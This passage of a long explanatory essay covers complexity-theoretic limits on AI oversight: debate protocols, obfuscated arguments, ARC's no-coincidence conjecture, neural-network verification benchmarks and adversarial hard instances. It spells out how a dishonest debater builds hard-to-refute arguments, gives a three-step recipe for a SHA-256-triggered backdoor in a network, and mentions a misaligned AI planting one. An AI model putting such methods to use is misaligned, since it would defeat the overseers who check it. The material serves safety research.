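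The judge in this proof understands single steps but never learns why the final answer is right. Hubinger stresses that the answer is always correct under optimal play, but that a polynomial-time human may be unable to verify it. A judge who doesn't assume optimal play can use debate only for questions in NP. Beyond NP, the judge's confidence in an answer depends on having other reasons to think the debaters play well.

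One commenter on the post objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. If so, and if PSPACE is larger than P, no real system can play optimally in all these games, and safety arguments about optimal players don't apply to the systems people will train. Another commenter agreed that trained models will not be optimal but thought their behaviour at the optimum was still worth knowing, just as a proof that a learning method would succeed with unlimited resources gives some confidence in it. This argument gives much stronger grounds for doubting a scheme that fails with perfect players than for trusting one that succeeds with them.

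The second commenter also doubted that a polynomial-time algorithm is a good model of a person. People can solve a SAT problem with fewer than ten clauses, although SAT is NP-complete, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. A strategy that a polynomial-time judge can follow may therefore be far too hard for a human judge.

A scheme that reaches a larger complexity class isn't necessarily safer. Imitation ranks last, yet a perfect imitator does only what the person it imitates would have done. The schemes at the top use much more capability, and the proofs don't cover what their models do when training falls short of the optimum.

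### Flaws that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people, including a series about physics questions. In these debates, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater shows that the number is not prime with a standard test, which is fast but does not find the factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these two claims about factors must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could also find the factors by repeatedly halving the range,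 as in the prime-counting debate.

The honest debater can only guess which branch of the argument contains the false step. If an argument splits in two ten times, it has 1,024 final steps. If only one is false, a debater who guesses at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano do not think that this trick would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that shape. The physics arguments worried them more, because honest and dishonest ones looked alike. Honest arguments were also long, and an error in any of many steps could ruin them. Two honest examples each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. A critic could object that a true argument probably contained an error somewhere, and an honest critic would have to make the same objection to an obfuscated one.

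They also explain how to make such arguments. The dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim the same way, and so on. After many rounds, either the claim under discussion is true or the debater has accumulated enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

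Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, overseers can trust only conclusions in MA, a class much like NP except that the checker may make random choices and has a small chance of error. Debate then loses most of its apparent gain from NP to PSPACE. An overseer can still trust an argument that is short enough for the debaters to check throughout, or one that would survive several errors. But experts often can't turn their good reasons for a belief into either kind of argument, because the reasons come from long experience, and the same may be true of AI systems.

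### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires that the honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In its simplest protocol with cross-examination, Alice writes out all T steps of a computation, including any human judgements it relies on. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't hide an error through obfuscation, because Bob can go through every step himself. The honest debater's work grows as T·log T, while the number of questions put to a human stays constant.

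Human judgement varies, so they also prove a version in which Alice states how likely people are to give each answer. In their example, an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges this estimate, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

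Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that the computation's sensitivity is at most K, meaning that if every probability of a human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by at most K·δ. The number of human answers needed grows with K² but not with T.

A constant number can still be very large. With K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million human answers to settle one challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not choose their constants for efficiency, and the version they checked by computer uses different ones. The theorem concerns how the amount of work grows, so a developer would have to calculate separately how much work a real debate would take.

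The protocol also needs a complete argument that a person could check step by step, and an AI system that can write it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this can be impractical. A system may reach a conclusion by a short route that makes sense only to another AI system, while the version a person could check is polynomial in length but still far too long to produce. The debaters would then have to expand only the disputed parts, as in the prime-counting debate, and the problem of obfuscated arguments would return.

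### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the debaters expand only part of the argument but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns more, on average, the closer his estimate is to her answer.
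2. Alice splits the claim under discussion into q subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false among them.
3. Alice earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his earlier estimate for the main claim and she correctly said whether that estimate was too high or too low.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it. After d levels of splitting, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates as the standard for the last claim.

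Suppose Alice makes a false argument from ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. His estimates imply that the main claim is false, even though he is confident in each subclaim. If Alice picks a subclaim at random, it is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, his error shrinks to about one percentage point, so she can't gain much from it.

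The difficulty is that Bob can treat a true argument the same way. He can reject its conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, which leaves an honest Alice with little to win. The theorem therefore assumes that true arguments are stable. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

Pr(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ·ε.

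If a conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, ρ equals q. If many separate pieces of evidence support the conclusion, ρ can be much smaller. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning the claim requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 even if there are thousands of studies.

The theorem has two parts:

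- **Completeness.** Suppose that, for all but a small share of questions, Alice can answer every subclaim and knows a stable way to split the argument. Then she has an honest strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average in nearly all such debates, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most s/ρ^(d+1) + η, where s is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is an error margin. This Bob is a program of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) that can consult Alice's own strategy.

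The protocol's soundness does not depend on stability, so an obfuscated argument fails whether or not it is stable. An unstable argument for a *true* conclusion can fail too, which makes the protocol more cautious but less useful. The protocol suits mathematics badly because one false step can destroy a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check and use the protocol for the rest.

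The formula for Bob's size limits where the protocol would be useful. With ten subclaims per claim, 2^(3q) is about a billion, but a five-level argument has only 10⁵ final claims, so the debaters might as well write them all out. The error margin also increases Bob's size. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, the guaranteed honest reward may be as small as 1/4,096. To separate honest from dishonest play, η has to be smaller than that, and Bob's size grows with 1/η². The formula is an upper bound, so a smaller Bob may exist. As it stands, though, the guarantee is useful mainly for very deep arguments with few subclaims at each level and conclusions that depend only weakly on any one of them.

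The proof also does not show how to find this Bob. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. The finished program is small, but training would have to find it, or something as good, another way. Theories that relied on evolution to supply the mind's heuristics had the same gap.

The guarantee covers the average over a set of questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any one of them. But it lets overseers tell whether training has worked. If Alice's average reward is too low, she either answers too many questions wrongly or lacks stable arguments for her answers.

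A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem, which was wrong under the original preprint's definition of stability, based on conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof with the definition given above. The revised paper is still theoretical. It cites earlier experiments, mostly with language models as both debaters and judges, which gave "some positive signs" that debate makes judgements more accurate. According to the paper, how to train language models under the new protocol remains the central empirical question.

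### Reading less, and doing without the second debater

A judge's time may be the scarcest resource. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can answer the question, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, this is about 23 bits.

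A judge who reads on the order of log n bits can provably decide every problem in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some extra information that depends only on the input's length. Reading time therefore need not be the bottleneck if the debaters are good enough. However, this general result assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not help with obfuscated arguments.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether the overseer needs two debaters. Debate assumes that the debaters are equally able, that they have the right incentives and that one of them is truthful, and any of these assumptions may fail. Complexity theorists have also known since the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Basic debate reaches the same class, so by that measure alone it is no better than questioning one system.

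Having a second debater becomes an advantage when the computation consults a black box, such as a person's judgement, that nobody can write down as a program. The theorem about debate still holds in that setting, but no single-prover method can work for every computation of this kind. For example, if the result depends on every one of a thousand human answers, an overseer who checks only a few could easily miss the one that the prover changed.

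Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. The overseer can then check a random sample. One version needs on the order of 1/ε human answers, or about 100 for ε = 1%, ignoring constants, but it is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time. They also give a one-query protocol for black boxes with a particular algebraic structure.

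Robustness plays much the same role here as stability does in prover-estimator debate, since both exclude arguments that depend on a single doubtful step. Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgements more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would reduce careless mistakes but not errors that most people share.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

An overseer might also look for evidence inside the system. In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC, 2025) conjectures that certain very surprising facts about circuits always have explanations that a program can check. The conjecture formalises a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, Gowers would expect someone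 to be able to explain why.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which map each string of bits to a unique string of the same length, so the input can always be recovered from the output. A circuit C on strings of 3n bits has property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For a random circuit this would be an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is roughly

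(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 5, there are 1,024 such inputs, and one would expect about 32 of them to give a matching output. The chance that none do is about 1 in 100 trillion. Some circuits do have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, in the form of a string of bits, and behaves as follows:

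- For *every* circuit with the property, there is an explanation of polynomial length that the verifier accepts.
- For 99% of random circuits, the verifier accepts no explanation at all.

An earlier version used the property that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. ARC dropped it partly because a verifier could do well without any explanation, just by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Sampling does not work in the reversible version. For n = 100, a random test of a typical circuit has only about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of finding an input that breaks the property.

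The 99% figure separates the conjecture from a claim that most theorists think is false. Deciding whether a circuit has the property is coNP-hard, so if the verifier had to reject every circuit that lacks it, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every "no" answer to a question in NP also has a short certificate.

ARC gives an example of a circuit on which mistakes seem unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases matter, and the chance that none of them breaks the property is about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier has to accept such circuits when they have the property, and the only explanation available may be that the first n bits are unused. But then it will also accept the 63% that lack the property. Such circuits are very rare among random ones, so the conjecture allows these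 mistakes.

An accepted explanation is therefore evidence that a circuit has the property, but not proof. The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone could find the explanations quickly. Earlier hardness results were about finding circuits in neural networks, and they would still hold even if the conjecture were true.

ARC is interested in neural networks, whose good performance on their training data would be an outrageous coincidence if the networks were random. It hopes to use explanations of that performance to estimate the risk of rare failures and to detect when a model produces normal-looking outputs for abnormal reasons. People would not have to understand the explanations, as long as programs could use them. ARC writes that if the conjecture is false, it might lose faith that networks can be explained in this sense and change direction.

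No one appears to have published a proof or refutation of the computational no-coincidence conjecture. ARC suspects that, if the conjecture is true, it can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics, though researchers might still find a verifier that seems to work. De Bona's *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) proves that, given a further plausible assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

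ARC has since concentrated on the more concrete goal of predicting a network's average behaviour from its internal structure at least as well as by running it on random inputs (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025, *Competing with sampling*). A million random tests will usually miss a failure that happens once in a billion inputs, so a method that beat sampling could be valuable for safety. The paper's matching sampling principle holds that a method at least as good as sampling exists for any computation that starts from a random input.

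Even complete success would leave part of the problem unsolved. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) lists "something to align to" as one of the necessary ingredients, meaning a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., December 2026) reports that a stronger version of the sampling principle is false. This version would have guaranteed a method that beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. The paper gives such methods for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample leaves open both the original sampling principle, which requires only a method as good as sampling, and the no-coincidence conjecture.

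## The case that worst-case hardness says little about practice, and the reply from adversaries

Nearly all the hardness theorems that critics use against alignment proposals concern the worst case, so a fast method might still succeed on almost every network, program or question. Sceptics of intractability arguments say this usually happens. They see little reason to give up on a safety method because of an NP-hardness proof, since engineers solve very large instances of NP-hard problems every day.

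The reply is that those engineers mostly work on problems that nobody is trying to make hard. People who attack AI systems might try, and so might a capable system with goals its developers did not intend.

### Ways around a hardness result

The writer Gwern Branwen collected many of the sceptics' arguments in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Gwern was answering a different claim, that hard problems will stop AI systems from becoming much more capable than people. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold, for example, had argued that mathematicians' work is safe for now because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, and had contrasted this with computers' success at chess and Go. But programs beat the best human Go players even though deciding who wins from a given Go position is PSPACE-hard if the board can be any size.

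If computational complexity does not stop AI systems from being capable, it may not stop overseers from checking them either. The table lists Gwern's ways around a hardness result and how well each one carries over to oversight.

| Way around | Gwern's example | Does it help someone checking an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt the theorem's assumptions | P might equal NP, or a quantum computer might be faster | Only if an assumption turns out to be false |
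| Use randomness | Fast algorithms that are occasionally wrong, run several times | Yes for common failures, no for very rare ones |
| Accept good average performance | Quicksort, a sorting method that is usually fast but has a slow worst case | Yes, if nobody chooses the cases |
| Specialise | Sorting only numbers, which is faster than sorting arbitrary items | Yes, since developers only need to check their own models |
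| Approximate | A tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest length | Sometimes, but a small gap in a safety proof can matter more than a slightly long tour |
| Change the problem | Barcodes on a warehouse floor, so that robots always know where they are | Yes, since developers can build models that are easier to check |
| Solve problems that people can't | Working out from a photograph where someone took it | No, this adds to what the AI system can do |
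| Use faster or more hardware | Specialised chips | A little, though the AI system may run on the same chips |

These arguments are more convincing about capability than about safety. An AI system can outcompete people by being somewhat better on average. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots would not need to solve every NP problem quickly, just to have "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave people. An overseer who promises that a model will never do something dangerous must meet a stricter standard, because a single exception breaks the promise.

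### Whether real inputs are too small for the theorems to matter

Pantsar's objection that people only deal with inputs of limited size applies to computers too. *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* (Besold and Robere, 2013) discusses an extreme version. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle it is no more powerful than a finite-state machine, a device that moves among a fixed list of states. One could conclude that theorems about inputs that grow without limit don't apply to it.

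Besold and Robere answer that a hardness result is best read as a limit on how large an instance a finite system can comfortably solve. The limit depends on the problem, the reduction used to prove it hard, and the hard problem that the reduction starts from.

The proof alone does not set this limit, since an NP-hardness theorem would still be true if every network with fewer than a billion units were easy to verify. But the reduction lets us use experience with one problem to estimate the difficulty of another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to turn a 3-SAT formula with v variables and c clauses into a verification problem for a network with c + 2v hidden units. Suppose that no SAT solver can solve some formula with 700 variables and 3,000 clauses, which is plausible because much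 smaller formulas have been too hard for solvers. The corresponding network has 3,000 + 1,400 = 4,400 hidden units, and any program that could verify it would also have solved the formula.

The smallest version of GPT-2 has 36,864 units in its perceptron blocks alone. Real networks are large enough to contain hard cases, so the finite-size objection is not enough to dismiss the theorems. Whether training ever produces such networks is a separate question.

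### Solving NP-hard problems in practice

The sceptics' best evidence comes from SAT. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough around 2000 that improved solvers by orders of magnitude. According to the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, hardware and software designers now use solvers daily, and the solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables.

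Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it finds the guesses responsible and adds a clause that rules out that combination. For example, a formula might contain the clauses "a is false or b is true" and "a is false or b is false". If the solver guesses that a is true, then b has to be both true and false, so the solver adds the clause "a is false". In a formula with 101 variables, that clause eliminates 2¹⁰⁰ assignments.

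Gwern cites a satellite-planning problem from the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen's work. Written as a formula, it had 19.89 million variables and 69.99 million clauses. Despite its size, Rintanen's program found a solution in 14.5 seconds and never had to undo a guess.

Other formulas are hard even though their meaning is simple. One family states that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. This is obviously false, but the shortest proof using the kind of reasoning these solvers use grows exponentially with n. With 51 pigeons and 50 holes, the formula has only 2,550 variables. Buss, in *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*, mentions this family and adds that nobody has a good explanation of why solvers do so well on industrial formulas. Some theorists think certain structural quantities are small in those formulas, and *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with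 SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017) discusses several candidates. Without an explanation, success on industrial formulas is weak evidence that solvers will succeed on formulas from a new source, such as a large language model.

Training neural networks is another example. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network with only three units, two hidden and one output, is NP-complete. Each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds gives the right answer for every training example.

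People nevertheless train networks with billions of weights, partly because they don't insist on three units. If the inputs are strings of yes/no values, you can add a hidden unit for each training example whose answer should be 1, have it respond only to that exact input, and have the output unit answer 1 if any hidden unit responds. This fits a million consistent examples with at most a million hidden units, without any search. The construction doesn't explain how real training does something more useful than memorising, but it shows that the difficulty Blum and Rivest found depends on a size limit that developers have no reason to accept.

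### Progress in verifying networks

Verification is closer to what overseers want to do. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested their program on the aircraft networks described earlier. Their runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, three programs answered all 186 questions about those networks with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

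The table shows how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the competition's benchmarks. To answer a question, a program had to prove that the network has the required property or find an input that violates it.

| Networks | Parameters per network | Questions the winner answered |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
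| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| All benchmarks in the main track | | 3,164 of 3,373 |

The largest network has about 10,000 times as many parameters as the aircraft networks. The winner answered 94% of all the questions, but almost a third of them are about the tiny sentence classifiers, and it answered 91% of the rest.

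Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The winner answered every question about VGG-16 but only 62% of those about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Some of the VGG-16 questions are easier than they sound because they allow only one pixel to vary. Another program reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the benchmark's designers had removed most questions with known violations, so a faulty program that always reported "safe" would also have scored well.

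Another benchmark tests image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs. The winning program answered 38 of the 60 questions. The designers had deliberately included hard ones. On six in ten of the questions, the same program had taken more than 100 seconds or failed in earlier runs.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 questions in the main track. Two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. If AI systems can improve verifiers this quickly, progress in AI will also help overseers.

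Still, these networks are small by current standards. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Many of the questions are also only about whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. The competition is strong evidence against the claim that NP-completeness makes verification hopeless, but nothing in it comes close to verifying a large language model.

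### Who chooses the cases

Many hardness proofs rely on instances that nobody meets in ordinary life. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of Tetris, a game in which players fit falling blocks together to complete lines. Even if a player knows the whole sequence of blocks in advance, it is NP-hard to calculate how many lines can be completed, or to estimate the number within any fixed margin of error. The proof turns logic puzzles into sequences of blocks. In a normal game the blocks arrive at random, and the proof doesn't show how hard it is to play random sequences nearly perfectly.

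A sceptic can say the same about the hand-built networks used in the proofs about circuits and verification. Trained networks may be more like ordinary games of Tetris.

But the blocks are random only because the game's programmers made them random. Bastet, a hostile version of Tetris, calculates which blocks would be least useful to the player and tends to send those. The rules are otherwise the same, but a good Tetris player will soon lose. A problem that is easy on average can stop being easy if someone benefits from changing the cases.

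Malik and Zhang (2009) write that SAT solvers exploit the "non-adversarial nature of practical instances". For example, a chip designer's formulas come from a chip the designer wants to work, and nobody gains if the solver fails.

Quicksort shows what can happen when someone gains from supplying the worst case. The simplest version compares every item with the first one in the list, divides the rest into smaller and larger items, and then sorts each part the same way. For a million items in random order, this takes a few tens of millions of steps, or a few hundredths of a second at a billion steps a second. If the list is already in order, each division removes only one item, and the total rises to about 500 billion steps, or more than eight minutes. An attacker can send such lists to a website that sorts this way and tie up its computers. Comparing with a randomly chosen item instead prevents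 the attacker from preparing a bad list in advance. Randomness works here because every list can be sorted quickly, but it doesn't help with an instance that is hard for every fast method.

Theorists need a precise assumption about how cases arise, and OECS describes one, that nothing in our environment does an *infeasible* amount of computation to make our problems hard or easy. This is weaker than the assumption the sceptics need, because it excludes an opponent with unlimited computing power but allows one with an ordinary data centre. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed in 1990 that, roughly, if a feasible process can generate instances of some NP problem that are hard on average, then some NP problem is hard on average for uniformly random instances. So a great deal depends on whether hard instances can be made with little computation.

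### Making hard cases cheaply

Cryptography depends on the assumption that hard instances of some problems are easy to generate. To make a hard factoring problem, you choose two random prime numbers of about 309 digits each and multiply them. A computer can do the multiplication in about a million steps, or a thousandth of a second, even with the method taught in schools. No one has published a way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. The person who sets the problem doesn't have to solve it, because they chose the primes. Buss includes formulas stating that a number has factors in a list of formulas whose solutions are probably hard to find by any feasible search.

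The general idea is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse on randomly chosen inputs. One candidate is SHA-256, a standard function that turns data of any length into a string of 256 bits. An attacker could use it to hide bad behaviour in a network as follows:

1. Choose a random 256-bit password and compute its SHA-256 value.
2. Add units to the network that compute the SHA-256 value of part of the input.
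3. Make the network behave normally unless the result equals the stored value, in which case it does something harmful.

Computing SHA-256 takes roughly 100,000 logic gates, and one or two ReLUs can implement each gate, so a SHA-256 password check would add little to the size of a modern network. Random tests would almost certainly never hit the password. A verifier that found the harmful input would have reversed SHA-256, which nobody knows how to do. A network can therefore have a violation that its maker can trigger at will but nobody else can feasibly find.

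An auditor who studied the weights might notice the extra units. But Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions of this kind, someone who trains a network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

The theorem about prompt filters described earlier also relies on messages that are quick to write but slow to read. Obfuscated arguments can be just as hard to check, and human debaters produced them without cryptography. In each case, someone can set a problem that is far harder for the overseer than for its author. High success rates on problems from chip designers are weak evidence of how well an overseer would handle such problems.

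### Limits on the adversary

Adversaries have limited computing power too. Suppose a developer trains a network honestly and an attacker can choose only the inputs. To cause harm, the attacker must find an input that violates the safety rule, which is the same NP-complete problem the verifier faces. A violation that is hard for the verifier to find may therefore be hard for the attacker to find as well.

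The 2026 competition suggests that this is limited comfort, because finding violations is often much easier than proving that there are none. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, searches for violations with a standard attack and then tries a quick proof. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 violations in the main track, 85% of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, 27% of the winner's total. An attacker with simple tools can therefore find nearly as many violations as the best verifier.

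The competition also had three benchmarks whose designers set out to make hard or misleading cases:

- **SAT ReLU** encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as networks, using devices like those in the hardness proof. Four programs answered all 100 questions. Three others found every one of the 50 violations but proved at most one of the other 50 networks safe.
- **ReLUSplitter** rewrites a network so that it behaves exactly as before but is harder to verify. The two leading programs still answered all 120 questions, with extra time for the rewritten networks. Some of the others did much worse than on ordinary networks.
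- **SoundnessBench** contains violations that its designers hid from standard attacks. The winner found 45 of them and SuperSimple found none.

This evidence is mixed. The designers' deliberate efforts defeated simple methods, and in SoundnessBench they defeated the same kind of attack that had worked well elsewhere, though the best verifiers coped with nearly all of them. But none of these designers used cryptography, and nothing in the results suggests that a verifier could have found the SHA-256 password.

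Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce a cryptographic backdoor by accident. A circuit that computes SHA-256 almost correctly gives outputs that look random, so partial progress doesn't reduce the loss and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Someone has to build the circuit on purpose. A misaligned AI system might do this if it had the skill and could write training code or edit weights, but developers can restrict that access.

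Overseers can also guard against hidden dangers by using a verifier that never approves an unsafe network. If an adversary makes an unsafe network too hard to verify, the verifier will run out of time and return no answer, and the developer can treat that as a refusal. This policy also penalizes honest developers whose networks are too hard to verify, and today that includes everyone who builds large language models. It also requires verifiers without bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid violation.

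Finally, an adversary may not need hard problems. Gwern cites documents that Edward Snowden leaked, which describe the US National Security Agency mostly getting around encryption instead of breaking it, for instance by intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and using flaws in common software. A misaligned system that wanted to avoid detection would probably also try the easiest methods first. The adversarial argument shows that guarantees for arbitrary networks are unattainable, but not that the first serious failures will involve cryptography.

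### How firm the assumptions are

The claim that an adversary can set unsolvable problems is less certain than the claim that NP-hard problems have no fast general method. The first claim requires one-way functions, which cannot exist if P = NP. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP would guarantee they exist, since every problem in NP might still be easy in the cases anyone could generate. In practice, the claim also depends on particular functions, any of which might turn out to be easy to reverse.

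Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 opinion piece, treats hard problems as nearly insurmountable. It proposes using them to contain AI systems, as cryptographers use them to build obstacles, and adds that serious people are mostly not worried about strong AI making cryptography useless. But cryptographers have sometimes been wrong about which problems are hard.

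SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, was a candidate for a US standard for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and had been under public review since 2017. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest recommended version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers acknowledged that it is insecure. The attack used extra information that SIKE's users had to publish, so it did not solve the more general problem on which the designers had based SIKE.

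An advance can also make a problem easier without making it easy. Many newer encryption schemes rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Someone might find an algorithm that solves such a problem in quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log₂ n) steps. For n = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with a million for n² and about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. The algorithm would be a great improvement in theory but could still be too slow to use.

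Neither kind of advance would show that P = NP. Nobody has shown that the lattice problems used in cryptography are NP-hard, and there are theoretical reasons to think they are not. A fast algorithm for them would not affect the theorems about circuits and verification. It would matter more for arguments about backdoors and filters, because an overseer who could solve the underlying problem could expose anything an adversary had hidden with it. The adversary could then switch to another function that still seemed hard to reverse, unless the overseer had a practical algorithm for SAT, which would make all such functions easy to reverse.

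## Whether the problem proved hard is the problem that must be solved

A hardness proof counts against an alignment proposal only if carrying out the proposal requires solving the problem that was proved hard. Researchers have argued over whether this condition is met in two other fields, human vision and machine learning. People can see and computers can learn, so anyone who proves either task intractable has to explain why it can be done anyway.

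### Searching an image without knowing what to look for

The computer scientist John Tsotsos began applying complexity theory to vision in the 1980s, and looks back on that work in *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (2017). The basic problem, visual matching, is to decide whether a goal image, such as a picture of a mug, appears in a test image, such as a photograph of a kitchen. In the unbounded version, the searcher can quickly test whether any given set of pixels matches, but may not use knowledge of the target to decide where to look.

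Any subset of the pixels might be the match. Tsotsos gives the example of looking for a hexagon in a sky full of stars. An image with P pixels has 2ᴾ subsets, and Tsotsos proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-complete. In the proof, each pixel j has a number dⱼ for how much it differs from the goal image and a number cⱼ for how well it correlates with it. The question is whether some set of pixels satisfies

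Σ dⱼ ≤ θ and Σ cⱼ ≥ φ, summing over the pixels in the set.

This is the same as Knapsack, the NP-complete problem of choosing items whose total weight is at most θ and whose total value is at least φ.

In a reply titled *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete*, Kube (1991) pointed out that the problem as posed has solutions that don't take exponential time. Knapsack is hard only if the numbers can be very large. Otherwise a program can go through the pixels one by one and record the best correlation so far for each possible total difference. If every difference is a whole number from 0 to 255, then 1,000 pixels have about 255,000 possible totals, and the calculation takes about 255 million steps, or a quarter of a second at a billion steps a second. In the hard instances, the numbers get longer as the image gets larger, and neurons don't signal brightness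 with hundreds of digits of precision.

In *Is complexity theory appropriate for analyzing biological systems?*, Tsotsos (1991) accepted that such solutions are valid but denied that they explain vision. He argued that they depend on components with no counterpart in the brain and that their running times don't match how long people take. Since people see without difficulty, he concluded that the brain solves a different version of the problem. He acknowledged that ruling out algorithms because they are biologically unrealistic is a non-standard use of complexity theory.

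If only biologically realistic algorithms count, Tsotsos also needs a separate argument that none of them is fast, because NP-completeness doesn't show that. But Kube's objection implies, as Tsotsos holds, that the brain solves an easier problem than the one in the proof. They disagree about what makes it easier, which for Kube is that the numbers are small.

Tsotsos answers that the brain uses knowledge of the world and of the task. He starts from the number of steps in a crude search, P²·2ᴾ·2ᴹ, where M is the number of features, such as colour and texture, that the system represents. Testing a match takes P² steps, 2ᴾ is the number of sets of pixels, and 2ᴹ is the number of combinations of features. The table shows how the search time changes for an image with 10,000 locations and ten features, on a machine doing a billion steps a second.

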